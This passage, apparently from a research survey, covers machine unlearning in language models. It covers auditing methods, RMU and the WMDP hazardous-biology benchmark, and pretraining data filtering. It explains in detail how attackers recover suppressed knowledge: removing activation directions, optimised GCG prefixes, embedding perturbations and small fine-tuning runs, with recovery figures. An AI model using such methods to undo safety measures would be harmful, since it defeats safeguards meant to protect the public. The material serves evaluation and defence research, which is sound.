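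A model used as the second control must match the original in everything except the forgotten facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds one by inserting invented facts into a model and then replaying exactly the same training data without the facts to be forgotten. The paper reports that evaluators may still give good scores to models that retain some of the knowledge if they measure closeness to the control only on questions that also appeared in training, as is common. It instead uses rephrased questions that were in neither the training nor the unlearning data.

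Where such a control requires too many resources, auditors can test for traces of individual records instead. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The success of these guesses gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which measures how far unlearned models can be told apart from models that never had the data. A large lower bound refutes a claim of successful unlearning. On image data and Shakespeare's text, the audit produced very small bounds for methods with mathematical guarantees, and large ones for gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retain set. A small bound does not confirm that the unlearning worked, because the guesses may have been poor.

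Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that training with a record and training without it can produce the same model. In that case, even a perfect test of the weights could not show whether the developer had used the record, and an outsider would have to rely on a verified log of the training. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even retraining from scratch proves nothing to an outside observer, so developers have to build verifiable evidence into the unlearning process.

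### Estimating leftover knowledge from internal vectors

Two 2026 papers avoid the problem of optimised prompts by looking at the vectors inside the model while it reads ordinary questions, as the activation patching described in the first section also does. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what the original and the unlearned model have in common. Let $Y$ be 1 if a question belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, let $B$ be the vector that the original model forms when it reads the question, and let $U$ be the unlearned model's vector. The information that $B$ gives about $Y$ splits into two parts,

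$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}.$$

The first part, which they call unlearned knowledge, is found only in the original model. The second, which they call residual knowledge, is also present in the unlearned model. They estimate residual knowledge by training one simple classifier on each model's last-layer vectors to predict $Y$, while forcing the two classifiers to agree. If half of the questions belong to the forget set, the uncertainty about $Y$ starts at 1 bit. If the classifiers reduce it to 0.6 bits, the residual knowledge is 0.4 bits.

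The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, along with forget quality, the standard score described in the previous section.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
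| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The last row shows a model without the knowledge, a comparison the soft token audit lacked. That model scores almost zero, and the unlearned models score 40 to 200 times as much. The ranking was the same for Gemma and Qwen models. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two attacks that undo unlearning, at 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for an attack that removes a direction associated with refusal from the model's vectors. A strong membership inference method did worse in every case.

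The figures are better read as a ranking than as exact amounts. By definition, the unlearned and residual knowledge add up to the information in the original model, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. In the table, it is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The retrained model's near-zero score is also a little surprising. That model was trained on the retained authors but not the others, so one might expect its vectors to differ between the two groups.

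A trained classifier, like a soft prompt, can add information of its own. A classifier that reads a vector of 4,096 numbers has about as many adjustable weights as one soft token has entries, and it could learn to recognise the authors' names from the questions. The retrained control makes this unlikely as the main explanation, since its questions contain the same names. RMU's low score could mislead for a different reason: RMU scrambles the internal vectors, and a stronger method may still be able to read information that a simple classifier no longer can. Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. A high score is a warning, but it shows only that the model treats a question as part of the forget set, not that the model could give the answer.

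Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, test whether a model knows a subject without training a classifier. They give the model each question twice, once as written and once with the identifying names replaced, and subtract the second internal vector from the first. The difference should reflect the model's response to the subject itself. They expect the differences for many questions to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. One of their measures averages the differences within each of ten batches of questions, scales each average to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between the averages. The squared distance between $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.08, and between two averages at right angles it is 2.

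The experiment tested ten chat models on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 TOFU questions about invented authors. None of the models could answer the TOFU questions. The vectors for those questions were more scattered in all ten models, with an average gap of 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 2. This is a large effect, but knowledge isn't the only difference between the two sets. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions concern several unrelated authors, so the TOFU vectors might point in different directions even in a model that knew every author well. Comparing one model's scatter on the TOFU questions before and after fine-tuning it on them would be a cleaner test.

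Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare), and compared the scatter with the success of four attacks. Gradient ascent on Llama 3 left no overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones, but the scatter hardly changed, which suggests suppression. When the attacker put examples in the prompt, more scatter went with less recovery (a correlation of −0.51). For GCG and for an attack that pushes the internal vectors in a chosen direction, more scatter went with more recovery (0.45 and 0.48, on the measures that worked best for those attacks). Peleg and colleagues suggest that dispersed vectors may offer these two attacks more directions to exploit, but they have not tested this. No measure predicted membership inference. An auditor would therefore need to know which attack to worry about before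 treating a lot of scatter as a good sign. Neither paper tested whether its measure predicts the success of soft prompts.

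## Hazardous biology knowledge unlearned from open models

Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppressing such knowledge without removing it gives little protection in an open-weight model. In 2024, a method called RMU reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Later that year, other researchers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy without teaching the model the answers. However, the test is multiple-choice, and picking the right letter takes less knowledge than writing a correct answer.

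### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test and the unlearning method RMU. In the paper's conference version, the test has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions.

The test is a proxy because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. Specialists instead wrote questions on knowledge that leads to the dangerous material, is close to it or is part of it. To check the proxy, Li, Pan and colleagues used 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar accuracy on these and on the published questions, both before and after unlearning.

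A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps.

### How RMU works

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular answers. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) instead changes the vectors that the model forms in one of its early layers as it reads. It minimises

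$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\Big[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\Big[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_0(t)$ is the vector for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The first term covers hazardous texts $x_f$, each with $L_f$ tokens, and pulls every vector towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The developer picks the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ at random before training and keeps it fixed, and $c$ sets the target vector's length. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the vectors for harmless texts $x_r$ where they were.

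Suppose each vector has two numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $c$ is 20, so the target is $(12, 16)$. If a hazardous token's vector starts at $(4, -3)$, unlearning moves it towards a point four times as far from the origin, in an unrelated direction. Li, Pan and colleagues found signs that later layers process such long vectors poorly.

Training changes only three layers. It uses the biology papers that the specialists drew the questions from, but not the questions themselves, so any fall in the score must come from generalisation. The harmless texts are from Wikipedia.

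Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2% for Zephyr 7B and from 75.3% to 30.7% for a model with 34 billion parameters. Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only one percentage point, to 57.1%. The most effective of three older unlearning methods lowered Zephyr's WMDP-Bio accuracy only to 43.8%, and it reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43 out of 10.

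Li, Pan and colleagues also tested for leftover knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the right option from the unlearned model's internal vectors. It did only slightly better than guessing. They tried GCG on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts are very few for a claim of robustness. They present unlearning mainly as protection for closed models, whose users can't access the weights.

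RMU removes more than it should. The same paper reports that it also erased introductory virology, which a biology student would need. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that the unlearned model reacts to individual words. When they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon wrote nonsense. In one test prompt, a single word fragment set off a distortion that also affected the vectors of nearly all the tokens after it.

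### Getting the accuracy back

Łucki and colleagues attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr and two versions they trained themselves, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO model represents ordinary safety training. They used a GPT-4 model to write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP papers, then used DPO to train Zephyr to prefer refusing these questions over answering them correctly.

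The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in per cent. The original Zephyr scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised text prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Selected weights deleted | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Activation directions removed | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

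(Feng and colleagues, in their 2025 critique, attribute the 62.4% to five retain-set examples, but the examples came from the forget set.)

Removing directions is the most revealing of these attacks. At each layer, the attacker averages the difference between the unlearned and the original model's vectors over many hazardous questions, and scales the result to a length of 1. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for this direction, the attacker then replaces each vector $\mathbf{h}$ with

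$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

while the model runs. In the earlier example, suppose that training has moved the hazardous token's vector from $(4, -3)$ to $(16, 13)$. The shift is $(12, 16)$, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 20. Subtracting 20 times $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ gives exactly $(4, -3)$ again.

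If RMU's training had brought its first term to zero, every hazardous token would have had the same vector, $(12, 16)$, leaving nothing to recover. An accuracy of 64.7% means that the real vectors still carried the information needed to choose an answer, with noise added. The attack uses the same directions for every question and calculates them from averages, so the directions themselves could hardly have supplied the answers to more than a thousand questions. Accuracy still reached 52.5% to 54.6% when Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions without the original model, by comparing hazardous questions with harmless text inside the RMU model.

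The fine-tuning result on ten retain-set examples is nearly as strong. These examples cover general biology and exclude the hazardous material by design. Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, described in the previous section, showed that such sets can share patterns, but ten examples are far too few to teach a model the answers needed to raise its score by 32 percentage points.

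Forcing an affirmative opening doesn't help against RMU, so the text prefix needed a new objective. Even when Łucki and colleagues supplied the first part of a correct answer, the model continued with gibberish. They therefore adapted GCG to search for a prefix that makes the RMU model's internal vectors resemble the original model's, to keep the noise from starting. They optimised the prefix on six questions and tested it on the whole benchmark. A 100-token prefix could hold many of the answers, as the previous section explained, so this recovery is weaker evidence than the recovery from removing directions.

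### RMU, NPO and safety training compared

RMU's protection was easier to undo than that of ordinary safety training with DPO. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, compared with 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. RMU did best only when the attacker read answers from the middle layers without changing the model. Ranking the three methods by this test alone would almost reverse their order.

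Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if any method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little to do with the forgotten material. All three models fail this test under the same kinds of attack. The researchers conclude from this that current unlearning, like safety training, mostly hides knowledge rather than erasing it.

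The evidence that hazardous knowledge remains in the model after unlearning is strongest for RMU. NPO resisted the attacks best and showed signs of deeper unlearning, but fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the knowledge in all three models. Some of NPO's resistance may come from general damage to the model. Its MMLU accuracy was 52.1%, six points below the original model's, and removing directions lowered it to 45.6%.

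The DPO model's safety training was also unusual because it lowered the probability of the correct option in questions with the same format as the test. A typical chat model learns to refuse whole requests, and might still give the correct letter the highest probability of the four. The comparison therefore shows that RMU is no more durable than DPO aimed at the same material, but not how DPO on general harmful requests would affect the score.

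### Sixty-five unlearned models under eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the Llama 3 8B chat model and saved eight copies of the model during training with each method. Adding one published TAR model brought the total to 65 models.

Gradient difference, RMU, circuit breakers and TAR were mentioned above. A fifth method adds latent adversarial training to RMU. RepNoise pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful text towards random noise. ELM trains the model to imitate a model without expertise in the subject, and PB&J removes the directions in the internal vectors that matter most for the forget set.

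The five text attacks were GCG, two other automatic token searches, a language model that rewrote a suffix, and a hand-written prompt. The six tampering attacks changed the input vectors, changed the vectors of an early layer, deleted unimportant weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. The table shows the best copy for each method, with its WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent and its conversation score out of 10.

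| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
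| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues rank the methods with an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(\text{fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{\text{original WMDP-Bio accuracy} - 0.25}.$$

General ability is a weighted average of two exams and the conversation score. Circuit breakers lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so their score is $0.43/0.45 = 0.96$, the highest. ELM came next with 0.95. Yet tampering brought ELM back to the original model's level and circuit breakers to within five points of it. The score measures only how well a method suppresses the answers without reducing general ability, so it doesn't show whether the suppression will last.

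Fine-tuning recovered the most knowledge. A single training step on 64 texts about harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The paper says that no fine-tuning run took more than 16 steps, but its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50, so the single-step result is safer to cite. TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

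The embedding attack in this study was similar to Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompt but more limited. It changed the vectors of the sentence that introduces the test questions, within a size limit, and added no new vectors. The attackers optimised one change on 64 questions held out from the test and used it for all the test questions, so a right answer could not come from forcing a particular response. The attack tended to work best on the models where text attacks also worked best. Fine-tuning was especially effective and followed a different pattern across models. Because of the size limit, the embedding attack's results probably understate what a soft prompt could recover from the same models.

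RMU's figure of 34% under the best text attack is well below the 53.9% that the adapted prefix reached on Zephyr, but this may not mean that RMU was more robust, because both the base models and the attacks differed. Che and colleagues used existing methods largely unchanged, whereas Łucki and colleagues first worked out why GCG was failing.

### Predicting one attack from another

Success rates for the different attacks are correlated. Three factors account for 89% of the variation across the 65 models and 11 attacks. Success rates for text attacks correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so a fifth text attack adds little information to the other four. The success of embedding attacks, early-layer attacks, weight deletion and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also correlated with the success of text attacks.

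Fine-tuning on biology texts is more useful as an upper estimate. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own text attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Correlations with the success of the institute's attack were weaker, and only weight deletion and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still predicted it well.

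These figures rest on fewer than 65 independent models, since most of the 65 are copies from eight training runs. Che and colleagues therefore treat their p-values as a rough guide rather than as formal tests. All the models also descend from a single Llama release.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

In most of these results, an answer counts as correct if the right letter has the highest probability among A, B, C and D, even if the model would write something else. Suppose an RMU-like model is asked for the capital of France and gives 99% of the probability to a meaningless word, 0.4% to the letter for Paris and 0.2% to each of the other three letters. This answer would count as correct, although a person using the model would see only nonsense.

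Feng and colleagues scored the RMU model with the optimised prefix in two ways. Its accuracy was 53.9% when they scored answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. The second figure is little better than without the prefix, so the large gain in letter accuracy did not carry over to written answers. How low 26.3% is depends on the original model's score under the same rule, because writing an answer is harder even for an intact model.

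They found a similar gap after fine-tuning. Here they compared two ways of choosing an answer,

$$\arg\max_{\ell}\; p(\ell \mid \text{question and options}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_{i}\; \frac{1}{|a_i|}\log p(a_i \mid \text{question}),$$

where $\ell$ is one of the four letters and $a_i$ is the full text of option $i$, with $|a_i|$ tokens. Fine-tuning mostly restored accuracy under the letter rule, but not under the text rule, particularly for NPO models. Recovery also tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Part of what fine-tuning restores may therefore be the habit of answering a certain type of question.

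The answer format can even reverse a comparison between methods. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest prompts that made each model answer correctly. RMU and NPO both made this slightly harder when the model had to choose a letter. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made finding such prompts harder, but NPO tended to make it easier than in the original model.

Łucki and colleagues had already noticed that higher accuracy doesn't always make a model more useful. They collected 24 prefixes for the RMU model and measured how natural the resulting text was. The prefixes with the highest accuracy didn't always give the most fluent text, and some models with recovered accuracy still wrote gibberish. Other prefixes made the model fluent and confident, but its answers were often wrong.

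An auditor can refute a claim that the knowledge is gone if the model picks the correct answer letter well above chance and the attack didn't supply the answers. The model must have kept something that distinguishes right options from wrong ones. A misuser needs much more, because they won't have a list of options that includes the correct answer. WMDP doesn't test whether the model can recall facts unprompted, state them intelligibly and put them in order over many steps, all of which a misuser needs.

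The 26.3% comes from one prefix, so it doesn't show that RMU leaves nothing usable. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples and removing directions each left the RMU model's MMLU accuracy slightly higher than before, so these attacks recovered biology answers without reducing general ability. A fairer test of what a capable attacker could get would be to score written answers from both the original model and the RMU model after removing directions.

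The choice of test also limits what a recovered score means. Che and colleagues compared scores on WMDP-Bio with scores on a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute and found a correlation of 0.64. After they accounted for this correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted results on the other evaluation.

Rybak and colleagues tested prompts in ordinary language on 100 WMDP-Bio questions and report success rates of 93% for a model trained to say "I don't know" and 31% for one unlearned with gradient difference. As with their TOFU results, repeated attempts and hints in the prompts may account for part of this. Repetition matters even more here because each question has only four options, so 20 random guesses would include the right one 99.7% of the time.

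### Newer methods in 2026

Many newer papers still measure forgetting by WMDP accuracy. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method with lower scores than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly better general ability. The method improves suppression, but RMU's score was already close to chance before anyone removed a direction from its vectors, so a slightly lower score can't show that more of the knowledge has gone.

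Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, provide an unusually clear illustration. They replace RMU's random direction with one that stands for a concept such as truthfulness, and they add it to the original vector. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the original vector for a hazardous text and $\mathbf{w}$ the concept's direction, the training target is

$$\mathbf{h}_0 + c\,\mathbf{w}.$$

With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr's average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its score on a test of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. But the training target is the original vector plus $c\,\mathbf{w}$. If training matched that target exactly and left the later layers unchanged, an attacker could subtract $c\,\mathbf{w}$ and recover the original model. A model could therefore score near chance without having lost any knowledge. Dang and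 colleagues built the method to study side effects of unlearning and don't present it as a robust defence.

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning withstand further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a method called BECON to NPO and then fine-tunes Zephyr on the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on 60 samples raises the accuracy of the model unlearned with NPO alone from 26% to 63%, about the level of the original Zephyr, but the model with BECON reaches only 36%. The improvement is large, but the attack was small, and most of the defences in earlier sections also did well until someone used more data or better settings.

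*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) improves the comparison by pairing saved copies of models that have nearly the same accuracy before the attack. If one model started at 25% accuracy and another at 35%, the size of the rise after fine-tuning wouldn't show which had kept more knowledge. The paper fine-tunes the paired models on some of the forgotten facts and tests them on others. Models trained with its method, MCU, recovered less than their counterparts.

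*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on the Llama 3 8B chat model. The experimenters fine-tuned each unlearned model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. After trying enough learning rates, they found that none of the methods prevented relearning. Shankar and colleagues, who surveyed research up to mid-2026, likewise found no method that matches a model retrained without the forget set.

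The relearning test alone doesn't show that the knowledge had survived. The original Llama scored 51% on the 255 questions, and the attack could continue until a model passed 60%, so the attack was also teaching the models things the original hadn't known. An evaluator would need to know how quickly a model with no prior knowledge of the subject learns from the same 1,020 questions. Models trained from the start on filtered data, which the next section covers, allow that comparison.

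## Models that never saw the dangerous material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on data from which they had filtered hazardous biology. These models provide the comparison that the relearning tests lacked. They resisted fine-tuning for far longer than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed.

### The filter and its cost

The filter begins with a keyword search that flags every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a Llama 3.3 model extract scientific terms from the papers behind the WMDP-Bio test, and 6,178 terms remained after checks. More than 90% of documents pass this stage. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then clear any flagged ones that it rates as harmless.

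The "strong filter" discards every flagged document without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final phase with more science and instructions. The "weak filter" treats the main data the same way but uses the classifier on the final-phase data, removing 5.0% of it.

On a test set in which about a third of the documents were hazardous, the blocklist flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous biology is much rarer on the web, so most of what the strong filter discarded was probably harmless. The classifier rated only 0.9% of the main training documents as more likely hazardous than not.

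Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 15,600 chip-hours (five days on 128 H100 chips). Filtering the data added less than 1% to the number of calculations, but it occupied 80 chips for a day and a half. That is about 2,900 chip-hours, or 18% of a training run, though a developer can reuse the filtered data for other models.

### What the filtered models knew

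Many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, and three other language models scored 50% to 55% when given only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a version without the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way. In another version, the model isn't given the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average of four general tests in the last column.

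| Model | All questions | Without guessable questions | Full answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

On full answers, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain their lower scores on the other versions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on the questions that were hard to guess, and the gap between them remained.

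Filtering had no clear effect on general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and a single training run per filter can't show whether such a difference is real. All three models are weak for their size because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, a test on which a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scores 72%.

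### Attacks on the filtered models

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. They then attacked all the models with text, changes to internal vectors, and fine-tuning.

One text attack put 16 solved questions in the prompt, and the other added a GCG prefix optimised on 32 questions that were not in the test. The filtered models resisted the GCG prefix better than the circuit breaker models did on average, but they were more vulnerable to the solved questions. Neither attack had much effect when the test compared full answers.

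O'Brien and colleagues did not append soft prompts. Their closest attack optimised changes to the prompt's vectors at five depths in the network, starting at or near the input, again using 32 separate questions. It was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but failed on full answers. They suspect that it relied on general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

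The attack fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 papers the test was based on, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted up to that point, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards had. The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge fully.

An attacker could train for longer. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, roughly 0.2% of the processor time needed to train the model. In the 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. When they fine-tuned on 80,000 of the documents the filter had removed, the attack was weaker than when they used the papers on which the test was based.

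### Ignorance as a control

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gave the clearest evidence that the circuit breaker model still had its biology knowledge. The circuit breakers soon stopped working and the model's biology score recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The models had the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same articles, so if the articles had taught the answers, the filtered models would have improved too.

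The attack on internal vectors raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, although the models still couldn't identify the right answer from its full text. This gain didn't come from stored knowledge, so a similar gain in an unlearned model would be weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. The embedding attack results in the 65-model comparison by Che, Casper and colleagues may have the same problem, because they were also scored by answer letters.

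Even fine-tuning can raise a model's test scores without teaching it facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with false information, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. Training on these texts often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suggest that the texts made the models more sensitive to biological vocabulary, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests.

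A filtered model also gives a more realistic baseline than random guessing. Filtered models scored about 40% on the full test, whereas RMU had pushed Zephyr, a more capable model, down to about 30%. An attack that raised an RMU model from 30% to 40% might only have restored its ability to take tests. The 65% that Łucki and colleagues reached by removing directions is harder to explain this way, but the 54% from their optimised prefix is within the range larger models achieved without seeing the questions.

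The filtered models are an imperfect control. They still scored above chance on the questions that were hard to guess, so they may still have some relevant knowledge. Llama and Zephyr also have no filtered versions to compare against.

O'Brien and colleagues published both the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can apply any unlearning method to the unfiltered one and run the same soft prompt attack on the filtered, unfiltered and unlearned models. The test would need written answers and a soft prompt optimized for an affirmative response, because a prompt optimized for the answer itself can produce it even from a model that never learned it. This would provide the comparison that the Harry Potter experiment lacked.

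### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of the WMDP papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no model resisted when the attacker both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. Anyone who has the abstract can read it without a model, so such a model might not help a misuser much. A soft prompt can supply information as an abstract does, and filtering does not protect against that either.

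Filtering also does not seem to prevent behaviour that requires no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from a 2025 project led by Pratyush Maini. One had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The table shows how much each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
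| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model appeared safe until someone attacked it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance. A model can learn to comply from any text in which one person does what another asks.

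The filter can also miss material. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with English text and took most of their hazardous examples from scientific papers, so the 98% detection rate may not hold for forum posts or other languages. To reduce this problem, they had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles for the classifier's training data. The blocklist also came from the papers the test was based on, and a developer can't assume their blocklist will match real hazards as closely.

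Filtering is even less suited to deletion requests. A developer can decide before training to leave out a field of biology, but can't know which people will later ask for their data to be removed. Retraining even one of these small models would take another 15,600 chip-hours each time.

### Filtering by developers and newer research

Developers have had mixed results with filtering training data. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for its open-weight gpt-oss models. They conclude that filtering can build a durable safeguard when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes only a narrow topic. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

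A 2026 study by Rathi and Radford found more encouraging results for larger models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. Undoing the effects of filtering also took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than undoing other safeguards.

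Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its hazardous abilities, but nobody has an unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restores.

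Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained a model on filtered data and repeatedly applied gradient ascent during pretraining to lower the probability the model assigned to medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text.

Relearning speed is an imperfect test of whether a model lacks knowledge. The suppressed model can hardly have known less than the filtered model, which had seen little of the subject, but suppression made it harder to teach. Relearning faster than an ignorant model is a sign of leftover knowledge, but relearning slowly doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the suppression training may have made the weights harder to adapt.

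### Training a new model on an unlearned one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a cheaper alternative to retraining on filtered data. They started with an experiment on how much a model's outputs reveal about what it has kept. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one, a process called distillation. This minimises the difference between the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ for the next token and the student's probabilities $p_S$,

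$$D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_i p_T(i)\,\log\frac{p_T(i)}{p_S(i)}.$$

If the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives both 0.5, the difference is 0.19. It is zero when the probabilities match.

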